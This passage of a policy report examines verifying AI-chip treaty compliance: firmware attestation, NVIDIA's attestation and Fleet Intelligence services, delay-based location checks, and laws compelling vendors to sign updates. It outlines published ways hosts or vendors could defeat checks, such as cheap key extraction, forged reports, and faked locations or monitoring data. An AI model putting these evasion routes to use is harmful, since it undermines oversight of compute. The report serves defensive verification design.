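One option is a firmware update that makes secure boot impossible to switch off. This stops the host from loading unsigned code but not code the vendor has signed. Hardware makers have tried such locks before and left exploitable flaws in them.

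Another is a hardware counter that goes up with every clock cycle the device runs without properly signed firmware, and can never go down. If inspectors find the same number as on their last visit, no unsigned code has run. The counter has to be large, because at a billion cycles a second a 32-bit counter would return to its starting value after about four seconds, while a 64-bit one would last for more than 500 years. Against a vendor, the counter should instead count cycles during which the firmware's hash is not on the approved list, because F₂ is properly signed.

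The verifier could also send challenges at random times and require a quick answer, as it would to catch BMC swaps. This works only if the measuring code is trustworthy and takes a new measurement for each challenge. Remote challenges may be impossible if the parties have cut the device off from outside networks for security.

Baker and colleagues describe two further methods that could show a device has not restarted. An electricity meter outside the chip can show that the chip has been running continuously. Or the verifier can send the device an encrypted password at start-up, and the device stores it only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If the device can return the password at the next check, it has probably been on the whole time.

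Evidence that a part has not restarted since it passed attestation at start-up is useful if the part can change firmware only by restarting, because it should then still be running the same code. The method fails for anything that can load code while running, including the main processors. Designers could prevent the monitoring device from doing this by making a full restart the only way to install its firmware. Reviewers would also have to check that F₁ never passes the password on to its successor.

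### Keys taken out of the hardware

A host can also defeat attestation without the vendor's help by extracting sk from a genuine machine, as was possible with AMD's Milan processors. All three tests then pass, no matter how well the parties chose R and protected the measuring code.

In 2025 researchers showed that attestation keys can be extracted cheaply. Their targets included SGX and TDX, Intel's technologies for protecting programs and virtual machines from a server's operator. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue had extracted an SGX key using physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. That attack worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

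*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to DDR5, the current type of memory. The researchers observed the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, and they used that repetition to recover secrets. They extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. Earlier researchers had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but the *TEE.fail* equipment again cost under $1,000.

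Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeons and the Xeon 6, the family in the DGX B300, as platforms the work covers. In Intel's view, the technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it cannot change the memory encryption with a microcode update.

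The vendors' position makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, since the cloud company guards the building. In treaty verification, the host guards the building and is also the suspected attacker. Chuang and colleagues describe two defences: checking that a machine is in a secure location, and accepting only listed processors known to be in such places. Neither helps a verifier if the host controls the location. The parties would need seals and cameras that both sides trust, or a monitoring device that keeps its secret key inside one chip and never writes it to external memory.

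Frequent challenges can help a little. Flashbots suggests sending them every few minutes to every few hours, so that a chip taken offline for an attack will miss some. But a host could blame the gap on a repair, and the challenges reveal nothing once the host has the key. Attackers can also extract some keys without physical access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel's processors that let attackers steal secrets and forge attestation reports using software alone.

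### What attestation still catches

Defenders of attestation can fairly reply that most attackers are not the vendor. A thief with a stolen firmware signing key can make a device accept malicious code, but that key alone does not let the thief add the code's hash to R or certify a false device. Even a verifier that uses the vendor's own list would catch this thief if the measuring code cannot be changed. The iLOBleed malware could not have altered a hash taken by a separate chip outside its control.

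Attestation also catches a careless or hurried vendor. Baker and colleagues expect it to detect at least the less sophisticated firmware trojans, and consider attestation fairly straightforward if the layers beneath the firmware are secure. On a device that meets the conditions of case B, a government that forced a vendor to sign one malicious update would get firmware that runs but fails attestation. To hide the change, the government would also need a false certificate, a copied key or a flaw in the approved code. Getting any of these would probably involve more people and leave more evidence.

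The verifier should therefore require attestation on every device that supports it and investigate every failure. The weight it gives a pass should depend on the device. If the vendor supplies R, can update the measuring code or could hold the device's key, a pass is evidence against tampering by outsiders but almost no evidence against tampering by the vendor.

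## Relying on NVIDIA's signed firmware and attestation services

NVIDIA signs the firmware that measures its GPUs, supplies the reference values for those measurements and issues the certificates that identify each GPU. A passing attestation report is therefore weak evidence about NVIDIA's own conduct. But NVIDIA's GPUs do most of the world's AI training, and several proposals would base verification on their existing features to avoid waiting for new hardware.

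### How an NVIDIA GPU starts

Besides the cores that do the AI work, an NVIDIA GPU contains several small processors that control it. In the Hopper generation and its successor, Blackwell, which includes the B300, the first of these to run is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). It starts from a boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the server's main processor, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

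Some boards also have an external root of trust, a separate chip that checks the FSP's firmware before the boot ROM checks it again. According to a reply in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, this chip also controls the GPU's flash memory and any updates to it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) attributes the reply to an NVIDIA engineer and identifies Microchip as the chip's maker.

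The next firmware usually comes with the GPU's driver. The driver copies it into the server's ordinary memory and sends the FSP the firmware's location, a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts a small program called the FMC. The FMC checks and starts the main firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU while it works.

NVIDIA signs all of this code. Because the driver supplies the public key, the chip needs a way to verify that the key is NVIDIA's, such as a hash of the key stored in fuses. The kernel documentation does not explain this step, so inspectors should ask NVIDIA where the chip stores that value and whether anything can change it.

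Accounts differ on what another processor, SEC2, does. Gu and colleagues found evidence that SEC2 produces the attestation report, but according to the forum reply, the GSP does the signing. The kernel documentation doesn't include SEC2 in start-up on Hopper and Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues think the driver's code allows Blackwell's GSP to start through SEC2. They think security doesn't depend on which processor does the work, because users have to trust both. That is true for a cloud customer, but a verifier that distrusts NVIDIA has to know which code takes the measurements and whether an update can change it.

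Changing a GPU's settings can also change its behaviour without new firmware. The kernel documentation describes settings for confidential computing, memory error correction and NVLink, which connects GPUs. A stored setting takes effect at the next start. NVIDIA's attestation covers some configuration as well as firmware, and a verifier should find out which settings it covers.

### Following one attestation report

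Suppose a verifier wants to check one GPU in a DGX B300. The table follows the process that Gu and colleagues traced on an H100, a Hopper GPU. The last two columns show what changes if the verifier runs the check on its own computer, with and without a connection to NVIDIA.

| Step | What happens | What NVIDIA decides | With a local verifier | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificates | The GPU and its driver return a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root | Which chips count as genuine | No change | No change |
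| 2. Revocation | NVIDIA's status service answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown" | Whether each certificate is still valid | No change | The answer may be out of date |
| 3. Report | The verifier sends a random challenge, and the GPU returns signed measurements | How the measuring code works | No change | No change |
| 4. Reference values | The verifier gets NVIDIA's files for the GPU's firmware and driver versions | Which measurements are correct | No change | The newest files may be missing |
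| 5. Comparison | The verifier or NVIDIA compares the measurements with the files | The result, if NVIDIA's remote service compares them | The verifier decides | The verifier decides |

In the first step, the verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot substitute another. The certificate chain runs from that root to an identity key, which is unique to each GPU and stored in its fuses at manufacture. The GPU also derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of some of its firmware. The identity key certifies the attestation key, which signs the reports.

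This resembles DICE, so inspectors could record the public half of each GPU's attestation key and reject any key they don't recognise, even if NVIDIA's service approves the GPU. DICE's limits also apply here. Gu and colleagues could not see inside the GPU to check whether an update can change the code that calculates the key, and NVIDIA could have kept copies of the fused secrets.

NVIDIA's legal terms for confidential computing, last modified in September 2026, allow it to collect information including a GPU's "device unique identity key pair". A key pair includes the secret key, which Gu and colleagues believe only SEC2 can read, so the wording makes the question of copies more pressing. This may just be careless drafting, since NVIDIA mentions only the device's identity and certificates in the privacy notice for its reference-value service. A treaty body should still ask NVIDIA for a written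 explanation.

The report in step 3 contains 64 measurement records and identifies the GPU's driver and VBIOS (the firmware in its flash memory). The verifier uses those identifiers to choose the reference files in step 4. A GPU can therefore pass with any release, old or new, for which NVIDIA has published valid files, unless the verifier adds its own rule about versions. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the revocation service also covers the certificates on these files, so the company should be able to withdraw a release it no longer trusts.

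NVIDIA is the single source of reference values, and it presents this as an advantage because the values are kept away from customers' systems that an intruder may have compromised. That is a good reason for a bank to use the service, but relying on a single source creates the problem in case A for a verifier that distrusts NVIDIA, because NVIDIA can approve its own malicious build.

If the verifier uses NVIDIA's remote service for the comparison, the service returns a signed pass or fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes separate entries that record whether the challenge matched, whether the reference files were available and whether the measurements agreed. Inspectors should keep these entries, because a missing file calls for a different response from a mismatched measurement.

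### Running the check without NVIDIA's servers

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that does the comparison on the customer's own computer. NVIDIA then cannot falsify the final result for a chosen GPU. But the local verifier still depends on NVIDIA for the reference values and certificate status, according to Intel, whose own attestation service can use one.

NVIDIA also collects the IP address and identity of the GPU with each request, so its records could show which machines a treaty body checks and how often. In Gu and colleagues' process, the verifier checks for revoked certificates before it requests the GPU's report. The time between the two steps is probably too short for a host to swap firmware, but a vendor cooperating with the host could use past requests to help it predict the next check. The verifier can avoid this by fetching the files and certificate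 status responses for every GPU on a fixed schedule, whether or not it plans to check them.

NVIDIA could also refuse to answer attestation requests. It announced that from 15 August 2025 users would need an NVIDIA access key, and that it would slow down requests without one. Commercial use requires a paid licence, and NVIDIA can audit the licensee's records. A treaty body would need guaranteed access, even during a dispute.

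NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, software that stores reference values and certificate status responses locally for sites with no outside connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. The stored responses expire, after one day in the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. If staff bring in new responses once a week and the verifier accepts expired ones in the meantime, a GPU whose key has been stolen could keep passing for up to a week after NVIDIA revokes its certificate. If the verifier rejects responses more than a day old, every GPU will fail whenever a delivery is late.

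Revocation also gives NVIDIA a way to harm a host. The chain includes a certificate for the GPU model, and revoking it should make every GPU under that certificate fail attestation at once. The GPUs could still do ordinary work, but a compliant host could no longer use attestation to prove its compliance. The parties should agree beforehand that a mass revocation triggers an inspection rather than being treated as a violation.

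The parties can take over some of NVIDIA's role. According to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, anyone can list and download NVIDIA's reference values from a public address. Both states could download the complete list every day from their own networks, keep the copies and compare them, so they would notice if NVIDIA had shown a file to only one of them. They could also approve individual releases and reject all others. However, they could not tell what an approved release does, because most of the code for confidential computing is closed source and NVIDIA encrypts its firmware images.

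### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA uses the same attestation tools in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent monitors the GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, memory, usage and errors, as well as the server's processor, disks, network use, drivers and containers (packaged programs). The agent sends data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs.

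NVIDIA says the agent is read-only and cannot change the server's configuration. The service also checks each supported GPU's firmware daily or on demand, using NVIDIA's remote attestation service. These checks work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. Hopper GPUs get the monitoring without the firmware check. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* also says the check applies only to machines that are not in confidential computing mode.

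The agent is open source, so customers can read its code and write a sample of its output to a local file. Installing it also requires a proprietary NVIDIA package, and the release does not include the cloud service. The published code therefore helps a host see what data leaves its servers, but not what NVIDIA does with that data afterwards.

According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers create and revoke the tokens that enrol machines, and choose how long the service keeps their data (365 days by default). They also sort machines into "compute zones" by location, but customers assign these labels themselves, so a zone is not evidence of where a GPU is.

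The host could probably also send a treaty verifier false monitoring data, because it controls the server and can modify the agent. NVIDIA describes GPUs signing their attestation measurements, but not their power or activity readings. A host hiding a training run has a reason to falsify those readings, unlike a cloud company looking for faulty GPUs.

NVIDIA has said that customers can verify a GPU's location with the tool, without explaining how. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses data from the servers and communication delays. The principle behind delay measurements is simple. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives t milliseconds after the request, the GPU's distance d from the trusted server is limited by

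d ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometres.

A reply after 0.32 milliseconds puts the GPU within 32 kilometres (20 miles). The host can make the GPU seem further away by delaying the reply, but it cannot make it seem closer, because it cannot speed up the signal. The host could still fake the location by copying the GPU's key to a computer in a permitted place and answering from there.

Such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) repeats the estimate from another news site. That accuracy is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait. The checks also don't show who is using the GPU, since a customer in a third country can rent it remotely.

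### From optional tool to condition of sale

In December 2025 NVIDIA presented its planned Fleet Intelligence service as optional and said that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and NVIDIA wants customers to use it in audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

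NVIDIA also announced a new national security team under a vice president who reports to the chief executive. The team's members have worked in government, and it will "engage stakeholders in the Intelligence and National Security community". The company will keep visiting customers to check that its products are where they should be.

Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA gave no start date and did not say which GPUs the requirement covers or what happens to companies that refuse. It is also unclear whether the US government will receive the data outside audits.

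NVIDIA was under heavy political pressure at the time. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a Senate committee about the smuggling of NVIDIA chips into China, and the committee's chairman questioned whether chip companies can be trusted without "perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Customers may not resist much either. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin 2026) quotes a sales executive whose customers in Malaysia would gladly adopt the tool if it helped them get approval for GPUs.

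The announcement is good evidence that NVIDIA will change its terms of sale to serve US security policy and that it wants closer contact with US intelligence agencies. A Chinese host should expect the terms to change again. The move from optional to compulsory took about a year and needed no change to the GPUs.

The agent is poor evidence of a firmware backdoor. Chinese officials questioned NVIDIA about such a backdoor in 2025, and the company denied having one. The agent is an ordinary program that the customer installs, can examine and can remove, although some customers would now break NVIDIA's conditions by removing it. A firmware backdoor would work without the owner's knowledge. A company trying to satisfy export regulators would probably introduce such a tool whether or not its firmware contained anything hidden.

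### Building treaty checks on GPUs already in use

The practical case for building verification on these features is strong. New security hardware would take years to design and install, and it would not cover the GPUs already in data centres. Current GPUs have identity keys, signed firmware and a working update channel. Fleet Intelligence also shows that NVIDIA can collect reports from many machines across many companies' data centres.

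These features suit US export controls well because the US government and the company that signs the firmware are on the same side. In a treaty between the United States and China, China would have to rely on a US company. How much that matters depends on what the firmware is supposed to do.

**Location checks** require the least trust. US lawmakers are considering mandating them in the Chip Security Act. In a treaty, they could help inspectors notice when GPUs leave a declared site, because a GPU that moves far enough can no longer reply in time. The host would reveal roughly where its GPUs are and how many it has, which it would probably have to declare anyway. But Chinese inspectors could not rely on replies from American GPUs, since NVIDIA could sign firmware that lets another machine reply in a GPU's place.

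Supporters of **licensing**, which requires chips to get periodic permission to run, like it because it would work on smuggled chips without anyone having to find them. On existing GPUs, however, the owner would first have to install the new firmware. A host that planned to cheat could keep an old driver and the GSP firmware that came with it, so the treaty would have to require the update and have inspectors confirm it on each GPU.

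NVIDIA opposes building remote shutdown controls into its chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that they create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. NVIDIA contrasts remote shutdown controls with optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence no longer fits that description for non-US neoclouds, although it cannot switch a GPU off.

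**Workload attestation** would show what a GPU has been used for, which is closest to what a limit on training runs requires. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel's attestation of a protected virtual machine works together with NVIDIA's attestation of the GPU. Intel's measures the software the virtual machine loaded, and NVIDIA's measures the GPU's firmware and configuration. A verifier could approve a program that counts computation and require the host to train inside a protected virtual machine running that program.

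NVIDIA's list of what its GPU attestation measures does not include the AI model or the amount of computation. A program in the virtual machine would therefore have to count the computation, and the verifier would have to trust Intel or AMD, whose processors attest the virtual machine, as well as NVIDIA. The *TEE.fail* attack has already defeated both the CPU and GPU attestation. The host would also have to run every workload in the protected mode, because a report from one virtual machine does not cover a training run elsewhere in the building.

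Gu and colleagues found other weaknesses on the H100. The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GSP, but it leaves some information about their order unencrypted in memory that the host can change. An attacker might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which could make a count of computation inaccurate. They also found 1,042 GPU register locations that still returned data to the host in protected mode, and asked NVIDIA what they do. They could not assess how CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, protects its data, because the relevant parts are closed-source. They tested one GPU at a time and reported their findings to NVIDIA, so a verifier would need to repeat the tests on current multi-GPU servers.

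Supporters can answer that recorded keys, shared copies of the reference files and a freeze on unapproved releases would make it harder for NVIDIA to change a GPU unnoticed. These safeguards would not expose a hidden function in the first approved release, and Chinese reviewers would need NVIDIA's source code to look for one properly.

Using another company's accelerators would raise the same questions. Gu and colleagues cite work on confidential computing for the IPU, an AI chip from the British company Graphcore, and say that designers generally have more freedom to customise the hardware of such chips. That could make it easier to add a root of trust that both sides have reviewed. But if Graphcore held the only signing key, the parties would rely on a British company instead of an American one, and China might see little difference.

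## Judging whether a government could make a vendor sign an update

A vendor that doesn't want to help anyone cheat may still sign a malicious update if its government orders it to. So whether China should care that a chip comes from a British company instead of an American one depends partly on what each government can make its companies do.

For each legal system, an assessor can ask whether the state can compel a company to give technical help, whether it can compel the company to sign code or hand over a signing key, whether it can forbid the company to tell anyone, and whether the company can contest the order. The second question needs its own answer because a company can help investigators in many ways without signing code, but a device will not run new firmware without a signature.

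| Question | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel technical help? | Yes for surveillance; unsettled for other purposes | Yes, from telecommunications operators, a broad category | Yes, from a long list of companies that includes equipment makers | Yes, from any organisation or citizen |
| Compel a signature or a key? | Unsettled. Courts have ordered both, but no appeals court has publicly decided either question | The law does not mention signatures, but several powers could cover one | Probably, if the update affects only chosen devices | The law does not mention signatures, but the general duty is wide enough |
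| Forbid disclosure? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with up to five years in prison | Yes |
| Can the vendor contest it? | Yes, though a secret court hears intelligence cases | Yes, before a tribunal that sits partly in secret | Yes, through outside assessors for some orders, and in court | Mostly on paper |

### The order to Apple in 2016

The best-known attempt to compel a signature followed an attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, in which two people killed 14 others. The FBI recovered one attacker's work phone, an iPhone 5c. His employer owned the phone and agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode. The phone imposed growing delays between wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. Software without those limits would have let the FBI guess the passcode quickly, but the phone's secure boot allowed only software signed by Apple.

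On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to provide a signed file that would disable the erase function, remove the delays and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. The update was targeted, because Apple was to write the phone's unique identifier into the file so that it would run only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI worked remotely.

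Apple asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that Congress had decided in 1994 which companies must build in help for wiretaps, had left out companies like Apple, and had since considered wider duties without adopting them. Apple said a court therefore could not use a general law to fill the gap.

It also relied on a 1977 Supreme Court case about a telephone company, in which the court considered how closely the company was connected to the crime, how heavy the burden was and whether the company's help was necessary. Apple said its only connection was that it had made the phone. It estimated that the software would take six to ten staff two to four weeks. It also said the government had not shown that it had run out of other options.

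Apple argued that the Constitution barred the government from forcing it to write and sign software it objected to, because code is a form of speech and because conscripting a private company in this way violated due process.

The two sides disagreed most about whether the order concerned only one phone. The government was right that nobody could edit the finished file to run on another phone, because the signature covered the phone's identifier. But once Apple had written the software, a version for the next phone would need only a new identifier and a new signature. Apple expected other prosecutors, and other governments, to ask for more versions. Malicious software for a monitoring device would likewise take very little work to copy to other devices after the substantial work of building the first version.

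In a footnote to its reply, the government said it had not demanded Apple's source code and signing key because it thought Apple would like that even less. It offered to demand them instead if Apple preferred.

On 29 February, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in New York, had refused a similar request in a drugs case. That phone ran an older operating system, and Apple could extract its data without writing new software, so the government was asking for less than in California. Orenstein still ruled that the All Writs Act could not give the government a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. He added that Apple would also have won on the three factors from the 1977 case.

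The day before the California hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered another way to unlock the phone. A week later it said it had the data, and Pym cancelled the order. The government appealed the New York ruling but dropped the case in April, after someone supplied the passcode. One magistrate had granted such an order without hearing Apple's side, another had refused one, and neither decision binds other judges. No appeals court has publicly settled the question since.

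The Apple case is weak evidence about how a treaty-related order would go. Apple could fight in public because the government had chosen an open criminal case. An intelligence agency that wanted to tamper with a monitoring device would use a secret procedure if it could.

### Lavabit and the demand for a key

A government that obtains the signing key does not need the vendor again, and the vendor's own records will show nothing unusual.

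The nearest US precedent is the case of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. In summer 2013 the FBI wanted data about one user, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, who had just leaked NSA documents. A judge ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private keys that protected the traffic of all his roughly 400,000 users, and to keep the order secret. Levison offered to collect the one user's data himself, but the government wanted it in real time and under its own control. He then supplied the keys as 11 pages of barely legible print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced them in electronic form. He gave in after two days and closed the company.

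An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, but mainly because Levison had not raised his best arguments in the lower court. It did not decide whether the law allows the government to demand such keys. The government still cited the case in its footnote to Apple.

Lavabit's keys encrypted traffic and did not sign code, but a government lawyer could easily extend the argument to signing keys. Vendors can make a key harder to hand over by generating it inside a hardware module that never releases it. This protects against an order to hand over the key, as in the Lavabit case, but the government could still order the vendor to sign software itself, as in the Apple case.

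### US surveillance law

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is closer to what a treaty partner should worry about. A FISA order can require a communications carrier, landlord, custodian or other specified person to give all the technical help needed to carry out surveillance, and to keep it secret.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows surveillance of foreigners outside the United States, and lets the government direct "electronic communication service providers" to help without a separate court order for each target. In 2024 Congress widened that term to include many other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. The wider term probably covers data-centre operators but not companies that only sell chips. A chip company that also services the machines or runs a cloud might qualify. Congress set the 2024 version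 to expire in April 2026, so an assessor should check the section's current status and wording.

Companies can challenge these directives, but only in a secret court. Yahoo did so in 2007 under an earlier law and lost in 2008. The public did not officially learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013.

These powers exist to collect foreign intelligence, which limits their lawful use. They could plausibly support an update that makes a monitoring device leak a Chinese host's data. They are a poor fit for an update that makes a device in an American data centre undercount a training run, because that update would collect no intelligence. China should therefore assume that a lawful US order is more likely to require a leak than a false report, and that the US government would need another law or the vendor's voluntary cooperation to get a false report.

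### The British notice to Apple

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 contains at least three powers that might apply to a vendor. Section 253 lets the Home Secretary give an operator a technical capability notice, which can require it to keep the ability to remove encryption it applied itself. A second power lets ministers order operators to take whatever steps the ministers consider necessary for national security. The third requires operators to help carry out warrants for hacking into devices, which is the most direct way to obtain a signed update. A judge reviews each decision to use these powers, and the operator must keep the order secret.

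All three apply to telecommunications operators. The Act defines the term broadly enough to cover many internet services and companies based abroad. A chip designer that only ships its products may fall outside the definition, but operating a cloud service to monitor or attest those chips could bring it inside.

In February 2025 newspapers reported that the UK government had given Apple such an order, requiring it to keep access to its users' iCloud data. Apple then stopped offering new British users Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data on users' own devices. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases.

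The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that ministers had issued a new order in September. The three judges who heard the case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) record that the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and that Apple brought a second one in July 2026.

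On 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice, which officials had refused to acknowledge for almost two years (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges have not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act cannot be used to regulate the security services a company offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than it needs to (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). A government spokesperson said the notice only requires Apple to maintain help it has given the police for years.

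The notice's contents are still secret, and nothing public suggests that it required Apple to sign special firmware. The notice is still good evidence on the third question. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US Vice President and Attorney General but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. If a foreign government can limit what Apple tells Congress, a treaty body should not expect a vendor to warn it about a similar order.

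Users could also see that Apple had removed a security feature in response. If a vendor suddenly withdraws a protection in one country without a convincing explanation, inspectors should treat that as a possible sign of a secret order.

### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, passed in 2018, covers companies that make or supply equipment and components for use in Australian networks, and companies that develop or update software for connected devices, even if they are foreign. It therefore covers chip vendors much more clearly than the British law does.

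Agencies can ask a company to help voluntarily, order it to use a capability it already has, or have the Attorney-General order it to build a new one. The listed kinds of help include installing software, removing protection the company applied, and concealing that anything has happened. However, an order to build a new capability cannot require the company to build one for removing protection.

The law's main safeguard is that no request or order may make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products or stop it from fixing one. This might not forbid a backdoor in every monitoring device, because the definition covers only weaknesses that affect a whole class of technology and leaves out those that a company introduces selectively into devices connected with a particular person. A second clause bars anything likely to endanger other people's data.

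An update signed only for one company's monitoring devices may therefore be lawful. The rule protects the general public from mass backdoors, but a treaty verifier worries about a few machines that all belong to one host. The Australian government would argue, as the FBI did, that tying an update to named devices makes it safe.

A company ordered to build something new can ask for an assessment by two outsiders, a technical expert and a former judge. It can also go to court, but only on limited grounds. The government's first full-year report on police use of the law listed only voluntary requests, which suggests that agencies prefer to ask before they order. The report did not cover the intelligence agencies.

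### China's general duty to cooperate

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Its Cybersecurity Law, whose amendments took effect in January 2026, requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. Neither law mentions signatures or keys, or rules them out.

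The Chinese telecoms company Huawei has disputed this reading. In 2018 it gave US regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that Chinese law does not let the government force equipment makers to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the opinion missed the point, because the written law does little to restrain the Chinese government when it wants something from a company. Clarke's argument is the better one for an assessor's purposes. Even if Zhong Lun read the statutes correctly, a company would need an independent court to enforce them, and there is no well-known case of a Chinese company refusing an intelligence agency and winning. The Intelligence Law allows people to complain about officials who exceed their powers, but those complaints go to the authorities.

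A separate set of Chinese rules, in force since September 2021, gives the state early knowledge of security flaws without requiring a vendor to sign an update. Companies that supply network products in China must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, and may not share unpublished flaws with most foreigners. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traced how these reports reach bodies that work with China's foreign intelligence service. If a vendor covered by these rules had learned of a flaw like EntrySign, the ministry would have known about it months before customers did. American inspectors should ask when a vendor learned of each flaw, as well as when it published the fix.

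### Open mandates and the Chip Security Act

China's duty to cooperate and Britain's power to order "steps" for national security are both open mandates, which set a goal and let officials choose the means later. An assessor cannot tell from the statute whether it covers firmware, because that depends on a regulation or order that officials have not yet written or have written in secret. The 2016 order to Apple, by contrast, specified the file, the phone and each function Apple had to change.

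The United States may soon have an open mandate written specifically for AI chips. The first version of the bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", with no examples. A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps that wording and adds examples, including visits to count the chips, statements from US-based companies that control them, and location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server. The Secretary of Commerce can also accept any other mechanism that shows with enough confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. As Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Commerce decides which mechanisms to use, so a company might have to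 change its firmware or only let inspectors in.

For treaties, some of the amendment's details matter more than its definition. The Secretary may require different mechanisms for different regions and different parties, which would give targeted updates a clear legal basis. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are ordinary processors and network switches. NVIDIA GPUs covered by a treaty could therefore lawfully run one set of functions in a foreign data centre and another in an American one.

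The amendment also contains reassurances that are weaker than they look. It states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. This wording does not forbid requiring a kill switch under some other law. And if location checks need no new hardware, they have to arrive as software or firmware, through the update channel that NVIDIA already controls.

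Congress has narrowed the bill. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), refers to studying ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how illegally acquired chips function. The 2026 amendment drops both phrases but still lets the Secretary study any other method of preventing unauthorised use.

As of 5 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. Beijing objected to all three, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply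 chains*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. According to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval they needed, and the final text of the defence bill was due within days. An assessor should read that text before relying on any clause of the June version.

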